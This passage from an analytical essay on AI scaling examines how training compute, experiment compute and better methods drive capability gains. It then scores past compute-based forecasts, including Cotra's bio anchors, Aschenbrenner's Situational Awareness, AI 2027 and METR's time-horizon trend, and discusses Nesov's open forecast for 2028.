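In 100 days at 16-bit precision, 100,000 H100s could run about 1,600 trials, each with a hundredth of GPT-4's training compute, if the trials kept the chips as busy as a final run does. A tenth of the cluster could run 160. If one idea in a hundred works and each success raises efficiency per FLOP by 5% (invented figures again), the large cluster's trials would yield 16 improvements, which together would more than double efficiency. The smaller cluster's trials would yield one or two, for a gain of roughly 5% to 10%.

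Real research has sharper diminishing returns than this, because researchers try the easy ideas first and have to come up with 1,600 things worth trying. But a developer with a larger cluster can still produce a much better model without a larger final training run. On a chart of ability against training compute, that improvement would look like pure algorithmic progress, even though it came from having more chips.

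OpenAI's total computing capacity was still rising fast in 2025, which may help explain why the best ECI score kept climbing even though the largest known training run hardly grew.

### Time horizons as a function of compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, put experiment compute into an explicit model of METR's time horizons. The model has two parts. The time horizon Y depends on effective compute:

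Y = constant × (A × C)^γ

where C is training compute and A the multiplier from better methods. The multiplier itself grows according to a standard formula from the economics of research:

rate of change of A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the compute spent on experiments. A larger λ means that extra experiments help more, and a larger β means that new ideas become harder to find more quickly. If E grows at a steady percentage rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that rate. Whitfill and colleagues then assume that training and experiments keep constant shares of a company's research compute, which gives

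growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of research compute

Halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon, because it slows both the growth in the size of training runs and the development of new methods.

To estimate γ, Whitfill and colleagues used different sizes of Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They measured the Llama models' time horizons directly, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred the Qwen models' horizons from benchmark scores. One shared slope accounted for 91% of the variation within the families, and 95% after they corrected for models trained on too much or too little text for their size. They found that γ was about 0.45, so ten times the training compute with unchanged methods makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long. The Rosetta Stone estimate for a tenfold increase in compute, converted into time horizons,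 is a horizon about 4.2 times as long.

Both figures are far below the 25-fold rise from GPT-4 to GPT-5. If GPT-5 used three times GPT-4's compute, as Epoch AI's central estimate implies, the extra compute accounts for a factor of about 1.7. Even if GPT-5 used nearly ten times the compute, the top of Epoch AI's range, better methods, RL and longer reasoning would have to account for the remaining factor of nine.

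The same γ yields another estimate of algorithmic progress. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows 3.3-fold a year, which requires effective compute to grow about 14-fold. If training compute grows fourfold a year, better methods must account for the remaining factor of 3.5. Whitfill and colleagues also estimate 3.5, close to an earlier estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024), but their 95% interval runs from about 2 to 37. Their estimate includes gains from post-training, which the earlier one left out.

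Whitfill and colleagues then applied the model to OpenAI's projection of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. In this scenario, AI models reach a 50% time horizon of one month in 2033 instead of 2029, and an 80% horizon of one month seven years later than the old trend implies. The scenario is meant mainly as an illustration. The delays get longer if the returns to compute diminish, and there are hints of this among the largest models in the sample.

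The model's most doubtful assumption is that compute, not research labour, limits the search for better methods. Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference, since halving the growth of compute still cuts the growth of the horizon by 45%, instead of 50%. AI systems that did much of the research themselves could make a large difference, but the model assumes they could not speed up progress without more chips.

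The historical evidence is also weaker than the equations make it look. Time horizons and OpenAI's compute both grew steadily from 2019 to 2025, but any two quantities on exponential trends would do the same, whether or not one caused the other. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their results for Llama and Qwen also fit other theories. Epoch AI finds that the growth of time horizons sped up by 40% in late 2024. The model assumes a constant rate, so it could explain the change only if compute had grown faster too.

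### Data that would separate the causes

The sample lacks data where forecasters most need it. Compute figures are scarce for closed models, and small models undergo fewer tests, as a comment on Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* notes. The best-documented model families come from Meta and Alibaba, and their largest models are smaller than anything a 100,000-GPU cluster would normally train.

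Outsiders would learn more from four training runs by one leading developer than from another hundred models on the chart. The developer would train a small and a large model with its 2023 methods, and a small and a large model with its 2026 methods, then give all four the same tests. The difference between sizes would show the effect of compute, and the difference between years would show the effect of the methods. If the newer methods helped the large model more than the small one, their gains would depend on scale. The developer could also separate the effects of RL and answer length by repeating the comparison before and after RL, and with short and long answers.

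Nobody is likely to run a large cluster for 100 days on an obsolete recipe. Publishing the compute of released models, with pretraining, RL and experiments listed separately, would take far fewer resources and would at least determine g in the formula. Developers already have much of the evidence on k from their own small trial models. Releasing it would take almost no compute, but it would show competitors how efficient the developers' methods are.

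## Capability forecasts based on compute and how they turned out

Several forecasters used compute to make predictions for specific dates, without waiting for developers to publish such figures. By late 2026, some of the dates had passed, so those predictions could be checked against what happened.

A single verdict of right or wrong is too crude for these forecasts, because a forecaster can be right about the chips and wrong about what follows from them. Each forecast below gets a score on three points:

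- **Compute.** Did developers build the hardware, or carry out the training run, that the forecaster expected? A figure counts as right if it was within a factor of two.
- **Ability.** Could models do what the forecaster predicted by the date given?
- **Route.** Did the ability come mainly from the cause that the forecaster named?

If a forecaster expects a larger pretraining run to produce an ability and reinforcement learning produces it instead, the forecast's success is weak evidence that the same method will work for the next larger run.

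### The practitioners' case for scale

In 2017, most AI researchers built a separate system for each problem, such as translation or speech recognition. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI and now chief executive of Anthropic, argued that they were being too clever in "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", an internal document of more than 25 pages. The journalist Kevin Roose has since published the first ten pages. Amodei had modest evidence. He had seen a speech-recognition system at Baidu improve with more data, more compute and longer training, and he knew that animals with bigger brains were usually smarter.

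Amodei compared building intelligence to making snowflakes. A chamber with the right conditions will produce snowflakes, but nobody can assemble one from splinters of ice with tweezers. Here compute is the raw material, the number of parameters is the size of the chamber, and the amount of experience is the waiting time, so compute is only one of several conditions. Amodei also wanted "interactions with a rich environment", which sounds more like reinforcement learning than like predicting the next word of a web page.

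The hypothesis is about what makes models better and includes no prediction of how much better they will be by a given year, so it can't be scored as a forecast. But several early OpenAI employees told Roose that the hypothesis had convinced them that scale mattered more than they had thought, and he credits it with starting the work that led to GPT-2 and GPT-3.

In "The Scaling Hypothesis", an essay written in 2020 after GPT-3 came out, the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen argued that lower loss should bring new abilities. On his account, a model first reduces its loss by learning easy things such as spelling and grammar. Its remaining errors involve harder things, such as what a character in a story knows or what follows from a premise, so it can reduce its loss further only by getting better at those. This is a good argument for taking small, late falls in loss seriously, but it does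 not give the loss at which any particular ability will appear.

According to Nesov, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said on a podcast that ten times the compute per generation seemed a good amount for working through the engineering problems. That is a judgement about how much a team can change at once without losing control of a run, not a prediction that ten times the compute will make a model a generation better.

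### Biological anchors

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra used the case for scale to estimate a date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reviews her report with six years of hindsight. The calculation had four steps:

1. Estimate the compute needed to train such an AI. Nobody knew this, so Cotra took several guesses from biology and averaged them, giving more weight to the more plausible ones. One guess started from the computing capacity of a human brain, another from all the brains in evolutionary history.
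2. Estimate how fast the compute available for a training run would grow, from trends in spending and chip prices.
3. Estimate how much less compute better methods would require each year.
4. Find the year in which the compute available would exceed the compute needed.

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 compute-based forecast for transformative AI centred on the early 2050s. In 2022 she moved her own estimate to 2040. A year later, Tom Davidson published a version of the model in which AI speeds up AI research, and the median moved from 2053 to 2043.

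In 2025, John Crox compared the forecasts' inputs with data from Epoch AI. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it had grown 10.7-fold a year. Over five years, that difference compounds to a factor of more than 200.

| Growth per year | Cotra and Davidson | Epoch AI's data |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | about 2.8 times (implied by the other rows) | 3.6 times |
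| Gain from better methods | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective compute | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

The forecasts were close on spending and chip prices. Part of the remaining gap in compute arose because they didn't account for training runs getting longer. On a logarithmic scale, about three quarters of the total error came from the estimate of how much better methods would help.

Cotra based her estimate of how fast methods improve mainly on one paper, which measured how much compute researchers needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The requirement halved every 16 months, a gain of about 1.7-fold a year. She then lowered the rate because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for an AI that nobody has built yet. This adjustment was reasonable, but it moved the estimate in the wrong direction. Later research found that methods improve much faster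 on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become easy. Cotra wrote at the time that she had spent less time on this input than on any other.

Davidson's model gives 2030 instead of 2043 when it uses Epoch AI's numbers. Roughly, growth of 10.7-fold a year lets developers achieve the same total growth in about 54% of the time, which shortens a wait of 23 years from 2020 to a little over 12.

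Astral Codex Ten treats the corrected date as a near-vindication of the method because it matches what people in the field now expect, but the date and those expectations could both be wrong. The corrected input is also uncertain, because estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of the gain may come from better data, not new algorithms.

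Several critics noticed parts of the problem early. The blogger nostalgebraist warned that an elaborate model could depend on one or two guessed inputs, and mentioned the rate of algorithmic progress only in passing. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research argued that using single values for such inputs, instead of ranges, made the forecast overconfident. Under the model, dates as early as those many people now expect had less than a 10% chance. Yudkowsky expected a new paradigm to make the calculation irrelevant. According to Astral Codex Ten, this has not happened, but he was right that the model's dates were too late.

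Cotra predicted hardware well but methods badly. Her date of 2050 for AGI can't be checked yet, although it now looks late to most people who follow the field.

### The claim that models had stalled for lack of compute

In June 2024, Patel and Nishball argued that capabilities had stagnated since GPT-4 "only because" nobody had greatly increased the compute for a single model. They wrote that the obvious next step was a model with several trillion parameters, trained on huge amounts of video, images, audio and text.

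Patel and Nishball were right about the hardware, since xAI had about 100,000 H100s running within months. They were also right that models would soon move beyond GPT-4's level. But the breakthrough came three months after their forecast from o1, whose pretraining loss was no better than GPT-4o's. GPT-4.5, the model closest to what they had described, arrived five months after o1. On Anthropic's version of the capability index, it beat GPT-4o but not o1.

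More pretraining compute did help, but it wasn't the only way to end the stall, and RL ended it first. The article also contained a reason to doubt its claim that more compute was the only way. Google's Gemini Ultra and Meta's Llama 3 405B had used at least as much compute as GPT-4, and Patel and Nishball blamed inferior architecture for these models' failure to advance further. If architecture could limit a model trained with plenty of compute, a better method might improve one without extra compute.

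### Aschenbrenner's clusters

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series Situational Awareness in the same month. He started from GPT-4's cluster and assumed that the compute of the largest training clusters would grow by half an order of magnitude, or about 3.2-fold, every year. The last column of this table compares his forecasts with what companies built.

| Year | Forecast cluster (H100-equivalents) | Forecast cost | Forecast power | What was built |
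|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10,000 | $500 million | 10 MW | GPT-4's cluster, the starting point |
| 2024 | 100,000 | billions | 100 MW | Colossus, about 100,000 H100s, roughly 150 MW |
| 2026 | 1 million | tens of billions | 1 GW | Colossus 2, 1.11 million by mid-June, 946 MW and $35.8 billion by August |
| 2028 | 10 million | hundreds of billions | 10 GW | Open |
| 2030 | 100 million | over $1 trillion | 100 GW | Open |

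This is very good for a back-of-the-envelope estimate, though growth was less steady than the two accurate forecasts suggest. In mid-2025 the trend implied about 300,000 H100-equivalents, while Colossus had about 200,000 GPUs. The next generation of sites caught up with the trend.

His investment forecast also did well in its first year. He expected worldwide AI investment to double every year from about $150 billion in 2024, which implies about $300 billion in 2025. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft alone planned about $320 billion of capital spending for 2025, according to a Reuters tally. Some of that was not for AI, but the tally also excludes AI investment by anyone else.

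Training runs are harder to compare with the forecast, which called for ten times GPT-4's compute by 2024, or about 2e26 FLOP. Grok 3, released in February 2025, used roughly twice that, so this step came almost on time. The next step, a hundred times GPT-4's compute by 2026, would be about 2e27 FLOP. That is more than four times the largest known run, though an undisclosed run may have come closer.

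Aschenbrenner gave a reason why a site could serve more than the training run it was built for. He counted the cost of the whole cluster rather than three months' rent because a developer also needs the chips for experiments, failed runs and other models. He also expected a large share of all GPUs to go to inference. He didn't anticipate a site like Colossus 2, which competing developers share.

### Aschenbrenner's predictions of ability

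The chapter *I. From GPT-4 to AGI* in *Situational Awareness* connects larger clusters to AI abilities. Aschenbrenner called it "strikingly plausible" that models could do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027. He argued that GPT-2 in 2019 was comparable to a preschool child and GPT-4 in 2023 to a clever high-school student, and that three causes would produce another jump of the same size in the next four years.

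| Cause | Expected gain over GPT-4 by the end of 2027 |
|---|---|
| Training compute | 100 times very likely, nearly 1,000 times plausible |
| More efficient methods | 10 to 1,000 times, best guess 100 |
| "Unhobbling" | Large, but not on the same scale |

His best guess was that the first two together would bring a gain of about 100,000 times. By "unhobbling" he meant letting a model use abilities it already has, for example by reasoning step by step, using tools or working on a problem for longer.

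He illustrated the first two causes by claiming that in 2027 a leading developer would be able to train a GPT-4-level model in a minute. As a rough check, all of Colossus 2 could in principle repeat GPT-4's original training run in a little under eight hours. If training methods became three times as efficient every year for four years, it could train an equally good model in about six minutes. That is still six times as long as he predicted, but the deadline is a year away. The figure mainly measures capacity, since a run that short would be impractical and no developer is likely to try it.

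The benchmark prediction was more useful. In mid-2024, the best model score on the science test GPQA was about 60%, against about 80% for people with a PhD in the relevant field. Aschenbrenner expected models to master the test within a generation or two. Grok 3 passed the PhDs' score in February 2025, but only with reasoning turned on. Larger pretraining runs had brought Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 most of the way to that score, and longer reasoning made up the remaining difference.

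Aschenbrenner's treatment of reasoning deserves more credit than it usually gets. Three months before o1, he wrote that models could use only a few hundred tokens of coherent thought, and that a small amount of RL might teach them to plan and correct their own errors. Going from hundreds of tokens to millions is a 10,000-fold increase in inference compute. Based on experiments with the board game Hex, he guessed that this could help as much as a 1,000-fold increase in pretraining compute. The conversion Ord later cited gives a similar figure, nearly 500-fold, though both estimates are rough.

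The weakness of the argument is that Aschenbrenner doesn't quantify unhobbling. If training compute or methods improve more slowly than he forecast but abilities still arrive on time, he can credit unhobbling. Because the forecast has three causes, one of them unmeasured, it is likely to be partly right about how the abilities arrived, whatever happens. He did say it would fail if developers ran out of text and found no substitute, or if models remained expert chatbots that couldn't work independently.

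In the introduction to *SITUATIONAL AWARENESS*, Aschenbrenner also predicted that machines would "outpace many college graduates" by 2025 or 2026. AGI Friday's *Retrospective Book Review* describes a reading group that went through the essays a year later and judged this absolutely true of homework and exams. The prediction is much harder to judge for the work graduates do in their jobs.

Other graders have assessed the whole series. *How did Leopold do?* (2026) calls revenue his clearest miss. He had suggested that a big technology company might earn $100 billion a year from AI by mid-2026, and the best figure in March 2026 was $60 billion. A commenter replied that being wrong by less than a factor of two wasn't bad, with the deadline still months away. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three major predictions as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too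 early to grade. An AI model did the main analysis for the first review and helped write the second, so neither is strong evidence.

Aschenbrenner expected open models to fall behind as the leading companies kept their methods secret. This is the prediction that the two-year scorecard marks wrong. The open model Kimi K2 Thinking roughly matched Grok 4 with far less compute, so secrecy evidently protected the leaders less than he thought.

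The deadline for his central claim about AI researchers is the end of 2027. Lawfare contrasts it with a survey in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance that complex knowledge work, such as AI research, would be automated by 2060. At least one of these dates will be badly wrong, but neither forecast can be judged yet.

### The late-2024 claims that scaling had stopped paying

In November 2024, The Information reported that Orion, OpenAI's next large model, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and an early believer in scale, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. The psychologist Gary Marcus, who had written in 2022 that deep learning was hitting a wall, took the reports as confirmation.

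Orion became GPT-4.5, and its lukewarm reception seemed to confirm the reports that this one larger pretraining run had produced a disappointing product. Anyone who took those reports as a forecast of general stagnation was wrong, because the best ECI score kept rising quickly.

Sutskever's version holds up better than Marcus's because he was looking for something new to scale. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems was one such thing, and OpenAI had already released o1 when he spoke. This doesn't settle whether pretraining itself had plateaued. OpenAI's published losses were nearly flat for a long time, apart from GPT-4.5, and then fell steeply in 2026.

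Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, had predicted something like this. Transformer reports that he wrote in 2025 that pretraining was not dead but "waiting for reasoning to catch up to log-linear returns". He meant that reasoning could still be improved with relatively little compute, and that developers would return to pretraining once each further gain in reasoning also required many times more compute. The timing of the fall in OpenAI's losses is consistent with that, although OpenAI has not disclosed whether larger runs or better methods caused it.

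Others thought the pause was mostly due to a lack of chips. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that to release a model every two years with 100 times the compute of the last, a company would have to grow its capacity tenfold each year, which he considered unrealistic. A three-year gap would require roughly fivefold annual growth, which might be feasible. Rohan Pandey, formerly of OpenAI, likewise said that people were giving up on pretraining before the new data centres were ready, and urged them to give the labs time.

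The chip shortage was real in early 2025, but it explains less of what came later, because by mid-2026 the largest sites could have supplied far more compute than any documented run used. Defenders of scaling correctly predicted that pretraining would improve again, but nobody outside the companies can confirm that the improvement came from the very large runs these defenders expected.

### AI 2027

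In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, and his colleagues published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario that ends in superhuman AI. In the scenario, a fictional leading company has trained its public model with 1e27 FLOP by late 2025 and is building data centres that could train the next one with 1e28.

The scenario's capacity forecast was roughly right. All the chips OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 could have supplied about 1e28 FLOP in 100 days, though they were spread across many sites and mostly used for other work. The largest documented training run, Grok 4's, used about half the scenario's 1e27 FLOP. No known run since has come close to 1e28.

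The AI 2027 scenario predicted faster gains in ability than occurred. Kokotajlo and his colleagues expected coding agents to score 85% on the software test SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best models that summer scored about 75%. Early in 2026 they graded their predictions for 2025 and found that the quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the forecast pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. At that pace, the progress forecast for one year would take about a year and a half.

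Self-grading risks leniency, but publishing a figure of 65% is hardly self-serving. The grade covers only the first year, for which the scenario assumed fairly ordinary progress. The scenario's dramatic later stages depend on AI greatly speeding up AI research, and progress in 2025 is weak evidence for or against that.

### Forecasts that ignore compute

METR's time-horizon forecast offers a simple comparison because it uses no data on chips and no scaling law. In March 2025, METR found that the 50% time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and extrapolated that trend by date.

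Extending the long-run line from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes in February 2025 gives about an hour and 40 minutes for August 2025 and about three hours for February 2026. GPT-5 reached two hours and 17 minutes in August 2025, and METR put Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours on a revised set of tasks. The extrapolation was within a factor of two after six months and too low by a factor of about four after a year. METR had noted from the start that the newest models seemed to be improving faster than the long-run line.

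Even so, extrapolating over time was more accurate than extrapolating from training compute. METR's trend of doubling every seven months gives about 17-fold growth from GPT-4 to GPT-5, while the slope that Whitfill and colleagues measured for training compute gives less than threefold. Actual growth was 25-fold. The comparison slightly favors METR's trend, because GPT-4 was one of the models used to fit it, but the difference is so large that this hardly matters. A trend over time includes the effects of better methods, RL and longer reasoning without anyone having to measure them.

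Forecasters who only extrapolate a trend cannot anticipate a change in its causes. They were surprised by the faster growth after 2024 and would be surprised by a slowdown now. A forecaster who tracks compute at least has a reason to expect a change before it appears in the data.

Expert panels have done worse than either trend, at least on benchmark questions that have already resolved. In August 2021, when the best models solved about 5% of the high-school competition problems in the MATH benchmark, professional forecasters predicted scores for June 2022. According to Aschenbrenner, the result, about 50%, was far above the top of their range, and the median machine-learning researcher had been more pessimistic than the forecasters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median expert expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030,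 and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding forecasting record) in 2035. AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025.

Extrapolating from model size also misled people about the MATH benchmark. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" said that merely increasing budgets and parameter counts would be an impractical way to achieve strong mathematical reasoning if existing trends continued, and that new algorithms would probably be necessary. A year later, Google's Minerva solved about a third of the problems with one answer each, and half of them when the most common of many answers was used. Google had trained a very large existing model further on mathematical text and prompted it to reason step by step. The paper was largely right that size alone wouldn't be enough, but readers who concluded that high scores were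 far away were wrong, because the additional methods turned out to be fairly simple.

### The scores

| Forecast | Compute | Ability | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra (2020): AGI around the 2050s | Spending and chip prices close | Open, probably too late | Methods contributed far more than expected |
| Patel and Nishball (2024): bigger clusters will end the stall | Right | Right | Mostly wrong, reasoning came first |
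| Situational Awareness (2024): a million H100-equivalents in 2026 | Right for the site, apparently high for the largest run | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Situational Awareness (2024): GPQA falls within two generations | Right for the 2024 step | Right | Partly right, size and longer reasoning |
| Situational Awareness (2024): AI researchers automated by 2027 | Open | Open | Open |
| Orion reports read as a general slowdown (2024) | No figure given | Wrong | GPT-4.5 did disappoint, but progress came from elsewhere |
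| *AI 2027* (2025), first year | Capacity right, documented runs low | About 65% of the forecast pace | Too early to judge |
| METR's seven-month doubling (2025) | None used | Right for six months, then too low | None given |
| Forecasters on MATH (2021) | None used | Far too low | None given |

The hardware forecasts did best, partly because companies have to order chips, secure power and find land long before a site opens. A forecaster in 2024 could therefore see much of the construction planned for 2026. Companies decide how to use the finished site much later, and forecasts of the largest single training run have tended to be too high, judging by the runs that outsiders can document.

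The forecasts were more accurate about what models would be able to do than about how they would get there. Patel and Nishball expected models to surpass GPT-4's level, and they did, but mainly through reasoning. Aschenbrenner expected models to master the GPQA benchmark, and longer reasoning accounted for part of that progress too. Compute may still have contributed in ways that a calculation based on pretraining leaves out, because developers with more chips could run more RL and more experiments and generate longer answers.

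The table also includes only forecasts that people remember, which were probably bolder than average. Nobody has collected all the predictions made from cluster sizes in 2024. Several of the nine rows depend on the same event, the arrival of reasoning models, so they are not nine independent tests.

### An open forecast for 2028

In a published forecast, Nesov reasons from chips to a comparison of abilities. He assumes that a leading developer will have about 10 gigawatts of its own computing capacity by the end of 2027 and will use 3 gigawatts of it to pretrain a model for 2028.

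| | 2026 model | 2028 model | 2031 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power used for pretraining | 0.3 GW | 3 GW | 11 GW |
| Pretraining compute | 1.3e27 FLOP | 2e28 FLOP | 2.2e29 FLOP |
| Text needed for the best result | 160 trillion tokens | 900 trillion | 3,000 trillion |
| Passes over the text actually used | 1 | 2.1 | 3.9 |

The 2028 model would have about 15 times the compute of the 2026 one. Nesov also expects it to be sparser, with 30 total parameters for every active one instead of eight. New hardware would make such a model practical to serve, and he estimates that the added sparsity doubles effective compute, for a total gain of 30 times. But he assumes developers have only 200 trillion tokens of unique text. Repeating that text and making the model larger than the ideal size would lose some of the benefit, so he lowers his estimate to perhaps 20 times.

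To estimate the resulting gain in capability, he looks back at an earlier increase in compute by the same factor of 20. A twentieth of 1.3e27 FLOP is about 6e25, which he thinks is comparable to the training compute of the base model behind GPT-4o, o3 and probably GPT-5.1. He therefore expects the 2028 model to exceed the 2026 model by about as much as Mythos 5 exceeds GPT-5.1 or Claude Sonnet 4.5. From 2028 to 2031 he expects a gain only about two thirds as large, because compute will grow more slowly and training text will become scarcer.

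The starting point is in doubt. Nesov has since considered the possibility that Anthropic's largest model of 2026 may have used 3e26 FLOP. If so, a 2028 run of 2e28 FLOP would be 67 times as large instead of 15, and a smaller increase in compute would have produced the gap between GPT-5.1 and Mythos 5.

The forecast also differs from the trend over time. GPT-5 scored 150 on the ECI, and the best model in June 2026, the month Mythos 5 came out, scored 162.5. If Nesov means a gain of about this size, 12 or 13 points, he expects less than half of the 28 to 30 points that two more years at the recent pace would add.

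ECI scores don't test this forecast cleanly, because they include differences in post-training, which Nesov tries to set aside. A gain of 30 points by 2028 could mean that he underestimated pretraining or that RL supplied half of the gain. Scores for the base models, or their losses on the same text, would help distinguish the two. Without these, readers can check his forecast of the size of the sites, and perhaps of the run, but can hardly check his main claim.
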